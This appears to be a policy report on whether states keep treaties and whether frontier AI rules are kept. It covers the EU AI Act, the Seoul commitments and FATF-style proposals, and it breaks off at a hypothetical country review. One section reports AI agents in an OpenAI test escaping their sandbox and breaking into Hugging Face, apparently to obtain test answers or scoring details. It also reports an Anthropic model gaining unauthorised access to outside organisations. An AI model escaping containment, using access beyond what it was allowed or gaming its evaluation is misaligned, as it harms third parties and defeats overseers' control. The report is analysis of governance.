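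Simmons had controlled for differences she could measure, such as economic growth and the use of IMF loans. Von Stein also wanted to account for differences that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's belief in open markets. She estimated three linked equations: one for whether a country signs, one for whether signatories restrict payments, and one for whether non-signatories do. If an unmeasured belief makes a government both more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments, the unexplained parts of the signing and restriction equations will be negatively correlated, and the treaty's estimated effect in an ordinary regression will include the effect of the belief. The correlation was −0.53 for signatories. She concluded that signing itself did little to constrain a government.

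Simmons and Hopkins (2005) point out in their reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, that a treaty can attract willing governments and still hold them to their word when circumstances change. Some countries may also have removed restrictions early because they were preparing to sign. Simmons and Hopkins then reran von Stein's model with the correlations set to zero, which assumes no hidden selection. For a country one year past its last restriction, the estimated effect of signing was 16 points, compared with 13 in her version. Hidden selection therefore explained only about 3 points of the 14-point gap between her estimate and the original 27. Most of the rest came from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction.

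Their own method matched countries that signed with similar ones that did not. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 points less likely to restrict payments. However, they found matches for fewer than 50 signatories, so the estimate is imprecise. Matching also can't remove unmeasured differences between countries, which was von Stein's original complaint.

Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, returned to the question with a model that makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the data. They found that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by about 6 percentage points among signatories and would have reduced it by 10.5 points among non-signatories. They interpreted the difference as a sign that signatories had less to change. The effect on signatories lasted about ten years.

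| Study | Fall in the chance of restrictions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Up to 27 points | Not shown here |
| Von Stein, as rerun by Simmons and Hopkins | 13 points, one year past the last restriction | 3.5-point rise to 28.5-point fall |
| Simmons and Hopkins | 24 points, in the year after signing | 4 to 43 points |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | 6 points for signatories, 10.5 for others | Not shown here |

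Signing most plausibly has a small, lasting effect. Braumoeller and colleagues estimated the link between the hidden causes of signing and of restricting payments very imprecisely, so their split between the two groups is less secure. Even so, an effect of 6 points is far smaller than the raw gap of 50 points between signatories and non-signatories. In the simple model set out earlier, the legal promise seems to slightly raise the reputational loss from a breach.

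### Incapacity or temptation?

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that enforcement matters much less than most theorists assume. Officials follow established rules because they don't have time to reassess each one every day, and because the rules reflect their governments' interests anyway. When a state does break a treaty, the usual reason is an ambiguous text, a shortage of money or skilled officials, or an economic or social change that the government could not control. Sanctions won't fix any of these problems. The Chayeses prefer to clarify the rules, help governments that are struggling to comply, and make states' conduct more visible. They also think a treaty can work with less than perfect compliance, as long as it protects the interests that led states to sign.

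They concede that nobody can prove that states generally keep their promises. They ask how a researcher should weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The best-known claim of general compliance comes from the lawyer Louis Henkin, who said that nearly all states obey international law nearly all of the time. But as *Coercive Enforcement of International Law* (2012) notes, Henkin also thought that retaliation and sanctions by other states played a crucial part in securing compliance.

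In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is high, but they think this is because most treaties ask for little more than states would have done anyway. They imagine a school board member who counts an orchestra's wrong notes at concerts and finds no increase after it loses most of its rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn.

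They measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and can punish cheating by raising tariffs again. To sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, each needs to threaten only two periods of punishment. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so even a threat never to cooperate again can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning applies to any treaty in which both sides would like to cheat.

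The Chayeses mention a case that supports their critics. Members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but whale numbers collapsed because the quotas were too high. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, which set national limits on air pollution in Europe, is also hard to reconcile with the Chayeses' argument. The limits were clear numbers and governments had about ten years to meet them, yet several rich countries missed some of theirs.

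Poirier and Hoffman's finding on enforcement also supports Downs and his co-authors, at least for treaties that require a lot. But a threat can't make a government do what it lacks the means to do. The treaty that many people consider the most successful used both approaches.

### Montreal: limits, trade restrictions and money

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Developing countries got ten more years. The parties later replaced the cut with a complete phase-out and added other chemicals. A two-thirds majority of the parties can tighten the limits on a chemical that the protocol already covers, and the new limits bind every party without a new ratification. This removes one of the usual advantages of soft law, which is that it is easier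 to update than a treaty.

*Lessons for COP30* reports that the Montreal Protocol has phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Because CFCs also warm the climate, Zaelke (2026), in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*, credits the protocol with limiting warming as well as protecting the ozone layer.

The protocol also bars parties from trading CFCs with non-parties, and parties agreed to restrict imports from non-parties of products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. South Korea joined in 1992, partly to protect its exports of cars and electrical goods. Taiwan could not join because the UN does not treat it as a state, but it followed the phase-out schedule to keep its export markets. Because Taiwan had no treaty obligation, its compliance is good evidence that market access mattered.

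China and India refused to join without help to pay for substitutes. In 1990 the parties created a fund for developing countries, and both countries soon joined. The fund has since given out more than $4 billion. In the mid-1990s Russia said that it could not meet its deadline. The other parties responded with a supervised timetable, foreign money to close its CFC factories and limits on its exports of the chemicals. Most of that response fits the Chayeses' account, though the export limits were a penalty.

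Some of the Montreal Protocol's early success would have happened without a treaty. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that many countries had already cut their CFC emissions by more than the protocol required in its first years. American companies were close to having substitutes, and the United States expected to gain far more in avoided skin cancer than it spent. The later phase-out in poorer countries is harder to explain without the protocol's fund and trade restrictions.

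Enforcement has depended on outside scientists as well as official reports. In 2018, researchers who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. They later traced about half of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using the chemical to make insulating foam. No inspector had found the breach, and China's own reports had not shown it. The Chinese authorities acted against the producers, and emissions fell again.

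### Chemical weapons: verified destruction and unpunished use

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons completely and has 193 parties. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. Inspectors also visit chemical factories, and parties may not sell certain chemicals to states outside the convention.

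A non-binding declaration would have struggled to achieve this, because foreign officials had to spend years inside secret military sites. But the United States already wanted to get rid of most of its old weapons, and Congress had ordered their destruction in 1985, long before the convention existed. The convention probably added proof that the other side was destroying its weapons too.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's record on breaches is worse. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria then handed over 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2017 a joint UN and OPCW investigation blamed the government for another sarin attack, on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate in the UN Security Council. In 2018 the parties voted to give the OPCW its own power to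 name attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step hurt President Assad much. After rebels overthrew him in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that there might be more than 100 chemical weapons sites in the country, several times the number he had declared.

The convention also gives any party the right to demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another party's territory. No government has ever used this right. One reason may be that finding nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite a similar demand in return. A right to inspect is therefore less useful when one government must first accuse another than when inspections are routine.

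### Kyoto and Paris: from binding targets to binding procedure

Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrial countries had to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. As a penalty, a country that emitted 100 million tonnes too much would lose 130 million tonnes from its allowance for the next period. But governments still had to negotiate the targets for that period, so an offender could ask for an easier one or refuse to take part.

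The Kyoto Protocol is a clear example of high compliance with low effectiveness. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Canada ratified it, let its emissions rise well above its target, and withdrew just before the first commitment period ended in 2012. The 36 countries that took full part all complied, nine of them with the help of credits from elsewhere. Much of the overall reduction came from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc after 1990. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

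Parties then agreed to an amendment adding a second period, from 2013 to 2020. It needed so many ratifications that it did not come into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is also a treaty, but it binds governments mainly to a procedure. Each government must publish a climate plan every five years, report on its progress and accept a review. Each chooses its own target and has no legal duty to reach it. In the last hours of the talks, American lawyers noticed that the text said rich countries "shall" set targets for their whole economies. The other delegations let them change the word to "should", so that President Obama could join without the Senate's approval.

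Softer targets brought wider participation. The Paris Agreement entered into force in less than a year, while the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven, and nearly every country joined Paris. Governments have not always followed even the procedure. Only 13 of 195 parties submitted their new climate plans by the February 2025 deadline, though more than 100 had done so by the end of the year.

Treaty form also did not give American policy much continuity. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined three months later under President Biden, and left again in January 2026 under President Trump. Because Obama had joined without Senate approval, his successors could leave and return just as easily.

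Binding form may still matter in court. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that governments aren't completely free to choose their climate targets, and that each plan must reflect the country's highest possible ambition. The opinion isn't binding, but lawyers can use it to argue about what the Paris Agreement requires. They would have a weaker legal basis for those arguments if the agreement had been a declaration instead of a treaty.

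### Exit from nuclear arms treaties

Nuclear arms treaties have had precise limits and intrusive inspections, but most of those between Washington and Moscow are no longer in force. The United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. In 2019 it left the treaty banning intermediate-range ground-based missiles after accusing Russia of deploying one. New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

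Both American withdrawals followed the treaties' rules on notice, so neither was a breach. A government that thinks its security is at stake can therefore leave a treaty without breaching it, and it is most likely to do so when the treaty's limits matter most. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

However, a treaty may change a good deal before it ends. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the intermediate-range treaty while each side's inspectors watched, and rebuilding such a force takes years.

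The end of New START also shows that a treaty's inspections are harder to replace than its numerical limits. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, it said it would still respect the limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Two rivals can observe such limits without a treaty in force, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the unratified SALT II limits in the 1980s. But Putin's offer did not include inspections, and neither side would readily open its missile bases to the other on the basis of an informal promise.

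### Soft law and hard law together

Most of these treaties exist alongside non-binding standards on the same subject. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, complain that scholars usually treat hard and soft law either as alternatives, from which states pick whichever suits the problem, or as complements. States also use them against each other. A government that dislikes an existing rule may promote a new one, hard or soft, to weaken it.

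The FATF's standards mostly complement treaties. In one of its 40 Recommendations, the FATF asks governments to ratify and carry out UN conventions on drug trafficking, organised crime, corruption and terrorist financing. It therefore uses non-binding standards to press states to accept binding obligations, and then checks whether they keep them.

Shaffer and Pollack's main example of antagonism is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. The United States relied on the World Trade Organization's rules, which generally require scientific evidence for restrictions on food. The EU promoted the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, a treaty that lets countries refuse modified organisms as a precaution when the evidence is uncertain. The United States never joined the protocol. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled against the EU's delays in approving modified crops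 and declined to apply the protocol, because not every WTO member was a party to it.

Such conflicts can also change how soft law works. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body, sets voluntary food standards. Since 1995, WTO rules have favoured governments that follow international standards, including those of Codex, so a Codex text can help decide a trade dispute. That year the commission's members approved limits on growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, over European objections. Shaffer and Pollack call this process hardening. Governments bargain over a soft standard as if it were a treaty, and the standard loses some of the flexibility that made it useful. Hard law can also soften when rival rules make a treaty's requirements less certain.

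They expect states to use hard and soft law as complements when the most powerful governments agree, and as antagonists when those governments disagree about who should benefit and who should bear the burden. States that know what they want and can gather enough support will prefer harder rules, while the rest settle for soft law. Weaker states that lose the negotiations may still resist putting the rules into practice. The FATF fits this account well. The United States and the large European countries broadly agree on what its standards should be, and most resistance has come later, from governments that pass the required laws but do little to enforce them.

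## What international rules cover frontier AI, and are they kept?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments and developers have made many promises about these models, nearly all of them soft law. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, but the EU has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models only since 2 August 2026. Developers have kept their voluntary promises unevenly, and those that missed deadlines seem to have suffered little as a result.

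| Instrument | Who has accepted it | What it asks for | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OECD AI Principles** (2019) | 38 OECD members and eight non-members; not binding | Broad aims such as safety and accountability | The OECD follows national policies but gives no grades | No formal penalty |
| **G7 Hiroshima code** (2023) | Developers that choose to follow it | 11 actions, such as testing models and reporting incidents | Developers describe their own conduct in an OECD questionnaire | No formal penalty |
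| **Seoul commitments** (2024) | 20 companies, 16 of them at the start; not binding | A published safety framework, and no deployment if risks stay too high | No official body; researchers and campaigners keep count | No formal penalty |
| **Network of AI safety and security institutes** (2024) | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Cooperation on how to test models | The members themselves | No formal penalty |
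| **UN scientific panel and dialogue** (2025) | Open to all UN members | No rules of conduct | The panel reviews science, not compliance | Does not apply |
| **Council of Europe convention** (2024) | 21 signatories; not yet in force | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A conference of the parties, once in force | No court or fines of its own |
| **EU AI Act**, general-purpose models | Any company offering such a model in the EU; binding | Documentation, and risk management for the most advanced models | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines, or restriction or recall of the model |
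| **EU code of practice** (2025) | Companies that sign; voluntary | A detailed way to meet the Act's duties | The AI Office | Closer scrutiny, and the Act's penalties if the company also breaches the Act |

### Soft rules without an inspector

Most international law addresses governments, but with frontier AI, the conduct of a few companies matters most. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, note that the OECD Principles commit governments only to their best efforts. 193 countries support a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, but it offers companies only "ethical guidance". Golpayegani and colleagues think such texts have limited practical effect because they are not binding.

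The record of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) suggests that being non-binding is not the main weakness of international AI principles. The FATF's Recommendations on money laundering are also non-binding, but they specify what a bank has to ask a new customer, and foreign officials visit to check whether it does. A principle that AI should be safe and trustworthy is so general that it would be hard to prove a government had broken it.

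The Hiroshima code is a little easier to check because the OECD has run a reporting framework since February 2025 in which developers explain how they carry out the code's 11 actions. Twenty organisations published answers in the first round. Readers can compare the answers, but they are self-reported, and participation is voluntary.

The national institutes come closest to inspectors. The British and American institutes have tested models before release, under agreements with the developers. The network helps its members develop common methods but can't demand access to a model. The UN General Assembly gave its panel of 40 experts an even more limited job, which is to summarise the science without prescribing policy. The accompanying dialogue is a forum for discussion.

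### A treaty that binds nobody yet

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU was the first to ratify it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania signed the next month, bringing the number of signatories to 21, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. In late October, the treaty's list of parties still showed only the EU's ratification.

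To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a three-month waiting period under Council of Europe rules. The EU isn't a member, so it counts towards the five but not the three. If four more signatories, including three member states, ratified in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

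Even then, the convention would require little of developers that European law doesn't already require. It excludes national defence and most research and development, and each party decides how to apply it to private companies. The EU has declared that it will do so through the AI Act. In Abbott and Snidal's shorthand, the convention would be close to {O,-,-}, like the vague ozone convention that preceded the Montreal Protocol.

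### Binding duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies to companies directly, without national legislation. It also covers foreign developers that offer their models in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must keep certain documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

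Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties because the Act treats these models as a possible source of "systemic risk", or large-scale harm. The risks include help with chemical or biological attacks, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system. Providers must test for these risks, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

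The code of practice turns these duties into specific tasks. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code's eighth commitment requires a company to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the system functions. The company must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. An official can check these tasks much more easily than a promise to develop AI responsibly.

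A developer doesn't have to sign the code. Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a developer can comply with the Act in another way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and Elon Musk's company xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, but both remain subject to the Act.

The European Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. A further regulation, in force since 10 August, governs how the Commission gets access to models and how a company can defend itself before a fine,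 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes that companies whose models may pose systemic risk received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

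It is unclear whether the EU's AI Office has enough people to judge the answers it receives. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* counts 40 people working on AI safety across the whole office. A panel of 60 outside experts advises them. The FATF runs its worldwide system with a secretariat not much larger, but it borrows assessors from governments that have supervised banks for decades. Very few officials anywhere have inspected a frontier developer.

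Binding rules can also be delayed. The EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, but it has not changed the date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

### Scores for voluntary promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as having outsiders test their models, labelling AI-generated content and protecting unreleased models from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the most detailed test of whether companies keep such promises, broke the commitments down into a rubric and scored each company on what it had made public.

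The average score was only a little over 50 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent. The top six companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which each scored at least 66 per cent. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. The other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent, and none scored above 60 per cent.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's controls. The average score for weight security was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. The researchers relied on public statements, so a company with excellent security would also get zero if it disclosed nothing about it. The low scores are therefore good evidence that outsiders can't tell whether companies keep this promise, but weaker evidence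 that companies break it.

The higher scores of the forum's members also have more than one possible explanation. The forum publishes technical guidance, which may help members comply. But companies that join a safety body may have been different to begin with, and von Stein raised a similar objection to the research on the IMF's Article VIII. Some of the lower scorers, such as Adobe and Palantir, are not known for frontier models and may have had less to report. The researchers suspected that the first seven companies to sign did better because the commitments already suited their business. The companies in the second group had more than 15 months before they were scored, so lack of time is a weak explanation for their lower scores.

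### Missed deadlines

The Seoul commitments make breaches easier to see because they set a deadline. At a summit in South Korea in May 2024, companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next major summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A framework should set out which risks would be intolerable, how the company will recognise them and how it will respond. Companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below their limits.

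METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, out of the 20 that had signed by then. Mistral of France and Zhipu of China were among those without one. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and said it would have a revised version within three months, but took about six. In July 2025, two months after xAI missed its deadline, the US Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling it gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

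Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about testing. Google, which had called the March release experimental, replied that it was honouring its commitments. The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing a report after a release, so neither side could prove its case.

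Publishing a framework on time also achieves little if the framework is weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice from every rival would have scored 52 per cent. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate or to say when they would pause development. The criteria are demanding and give credit for written detail, so the scores don't measure how the companies behave. But if a limit isn't quantified, outsiders can hardly establish that the company has exceeded it.

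Companies can also change a promise before it becomes inconvenient to keep. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Members of the Basel Committee similarly delayed bank capital rules because others had delayed them.

Legislators have since made part of the Seoul promise more binding. Signatories of the EU's code have to write a safety framework, and a California law in effect since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish one and follow it. A company that misses the next deadline may face legal consequences as well as bad press.

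### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Agents are systems that use AI models to carry out tasks with little human direction. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

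Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications. It believed they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR, which published a brief independent investigation in August, thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

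OpenAI published its own report on 26 August and promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. In November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it said that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and reviews each model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI announced the first of these changes in procedure before any court or regulator had ordered it to act. But regulators were watching, so the timing doesn't show whether it acted to protect its reputation or because it feared the law.

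### Regulators respond

Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act about the break-in. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The inquiry also covers Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both given documents to the AI Office voluntarily, but that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November, the European Commission confirmed in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* that it had asked the two companies about every instance in which a model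 had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal proceedings could begin that month.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers what happened. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were using experimental models in a test. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins when its main training run starts, and loss of control is one of the risks that providers must manage. The exemption would also be harder to claim if the agents were running on a model that Europeans could already buy. Cornelißen notes that the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU. If the exemption applies, the Act will be weakest for a developer's newest models,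 which may also be the most dangerous.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance and that the company misled the public about safety, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law.

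Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, but told the public about only 27, Xinhua reports. The court hasn't ruled on the allegations, and the two counts may not use the same definition of an incident. If the figures are right, the public knew of roughly a third of the cases disclosed to investigators, and the chance of detection, in the simple model set out earlier, was low until somebody with legal powers asked.

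The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the suit names two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, they would pay $400,000, a trivial sum for a large developer. If it instead counted each person misled as a separate violation, a million people would bring the total to $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and is seeking orders that would force the company to change how it works, which could matter more than the fine.

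### Has a bad reputation cost developers anything?

The known consequences for OpenAI are mostly legal. There is no good public evidence that customers or investors left because of the break-in, and there are reasons to expect any such loss to be small.

Most of the harm fell on Hugging Face, a third party. OpenAI said that the incident did not affect its own customer data, products or service. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), by John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo, examines financial firms punished by British regulators. The firms' market value fell by about nine times the fine when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, but there was no significant reputational loss when it had hurt third parties. This suggests that most of OpenAI's customers would stay, although AI developers are a different kind of business, and a company that lets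 OpenAI's agents into its own network has good reason to care how they behave elsewhere.

Customers who did want to leave might also doubt that another lab would be better. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that every major AI lab had identified the same problem, and Anthropic's incident gives his argument some support. Simmons similarly argued that investors hardly hold payment restrictions against a government when its whole region imposes them. The spokesman's statement also plays down what is special about the case and promises improvement, much like the defences that Morse and Pratt found among accused governments.

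A fall in OpenAI's sales or value after July could have causes other than lost trust. Investors would also be allowing for fines and court orders, and customers often change suppliers for price and quality. A fair test would compare OpenAI with rivals that had no such incident, before and after the announcement, and would examine the months before California sued separately.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits fraudulent business practices, so a voluntary statement about safety may become evidence that a company deceived the public, even though nobody could enforce the statement as a promise. If California wins on this point, developers will have more reason to keep their word. They will also have a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises, because a company that never said anything about safety would be harder to sue for deception.

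Under current international rules, the conduct of American AI developers has little effect on the reputation of the United States. The companies made the Seoul commitments in their own names, so a company that breaks them does not put its government in breach. The OECD Principles commit the American government, but they are too general for an accident at a California lab to count as a violation. By contrast, the FATF grades countries on how well they supervise their banks, so a careless bank can help put its country on a public list. No AI instrument now in force grades governments on how well they supervise developers.

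## What could an AI body modelled on the FATF withhold?

Several researchers have proposed an international body that would grade governments on how well they supervise AI developers. For a bad grade to matter, someone would have to withhold something the country wants. New AI chips and rented computing power are the most promising candidates, because a few companies supply most of them and substitutes are hard to find. Developers could cut off access to leading models faster, but users could replace those models more easily. Closing large markets could hurt a great deal, but customs officers would struggle to tell which goods to stop.

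### What the proposals take from the FATF

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches four possible institutions. Its co-authors include staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Duncan Snidal, who helped devise the shorthand for hard and soft law. The institution closest to the FATF is an "Advanced AI Governance Organization", which would set safety standards, help governments adopt them and perhaps monitor whether they do. Monitoring could range from governments reporting on themselves, as under the Paris Agreement, to inspectors visiting large data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. The FATF's method falls between these, since it examines governments and leaves them to examine companies.

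Ho and colleagues expected three main difficulties. Governments agree on standards slowly while AI changes quickly. It is hard to decide which systems to cover, because a frontier model may be outdated and widely available a year later. Governments also need a reason to take part, such as access to AI technology or computing power, or import restrictions on AI from countries that the organisation has not certified. Ho and colleagues compare these restrictions to closing airspace to airlines from countries that the UN's aviation agency has not certified. The comparison is loose, because the agency audits countries but the United States and the European Union decide for themselves whom to keep out.

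*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed design. Its International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or individual AI projects. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. National regulators would deal with the developers, so international inspectors would not need to see companies' secrets. The scheme would not cover military AI.

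A country is in good standing with the FATF until reviewers find serious faults, whereas under certification it lacks good standing until reviewers approve it. Certification gives governments a stronger reason to cooperate, but it also means that a poor country with no AI industry and few trained officials starts without good standing.

Trager and colleagues would also let the organisation make enforcement a condition of certification. A government that kept trading freely with uncertified countries would then lose its own certificate. This would reverse Thompson's sanctioners' dilemma, because governments would have to act together to avoid imposing sanctions. The FATF's Recommendation 19 has a similar but weaker effect, since a government that ignores it risks only a worse rating.

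The rule works only if enough large markets join. A country that sold 60 per cent of its AI-related exports to certified countries and 5 per cent to uncertified ones would enforce the ban to protect the 60 per cent. If only a few small countries had joined, the shares might be reversed, and the country would do better to leave. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start the scheme and expand it later, but that group would have to include some of the main buyers or suppliers.

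Shankar's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model* focuses more on how the FATF grew. It began as a G7 project and now includes China and Saudi Arabia, so the G7's Hiroshima code for AI developers might spread similarly. National AI safety institutes could cooperate as financial intelligence units do, and regional bodies could adapt the standards to local risks. But Shankar doubts that the FATF's lists would transfer easily. Limiting access to AI models or cloud services in risky countries would first require the G7 to agree much more closely on AI policy and data protection.

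In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026), a former chair of the FATF's risk group, prefers the financial model to nuclear arms control because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure already spread around the world. She proposes that expert panels from governments and industry assess both companies and states. The panels would look at real-world outcomes, since technical rules would be obsolete within months. Those that complied would gain market access, while the rest would face rising costs.

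Outcomes are harder to judge in AI than in finance. FATF evaluators can count prosecutions and confiscations, but a country that has never had an AI disaster may have good regulators or may just have been lucky. Industry members of a panel could also have a stake in the result, as the World Bank did in its Doing Business ranking.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield prefers the nuclear model that Wagman rejects. Belfield's proposed international agency would set standards, carry out inspections and promote access to AI's benefits. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Belfield would add a secure-chips agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors could catch a government that misleads its peers, but Ho and colleagues point out that governments find intrusive monitoring harder to accept.

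Grading countries is the easy part of an AI body's work, since *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already sorts them into tiers from S down to D. A country reaches Tier C with a national strategy and an ethical framework, Tier B with dedicated legislation or rules, and Tier A if its regulators have also acted. These tiers are close to the FATF's ratings of technical compliance, and readers can learn little from them about whether an inspector has ever stopped a dangerous training run.

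### A review of a hypothetical country

Norland is a hypothetical country with cheap electricity. A foreign company owns a data centre there with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips and rents them to AI developers. Norland has an AI strategy and an ethics code, but no official knows what the data centre's customers are doing.

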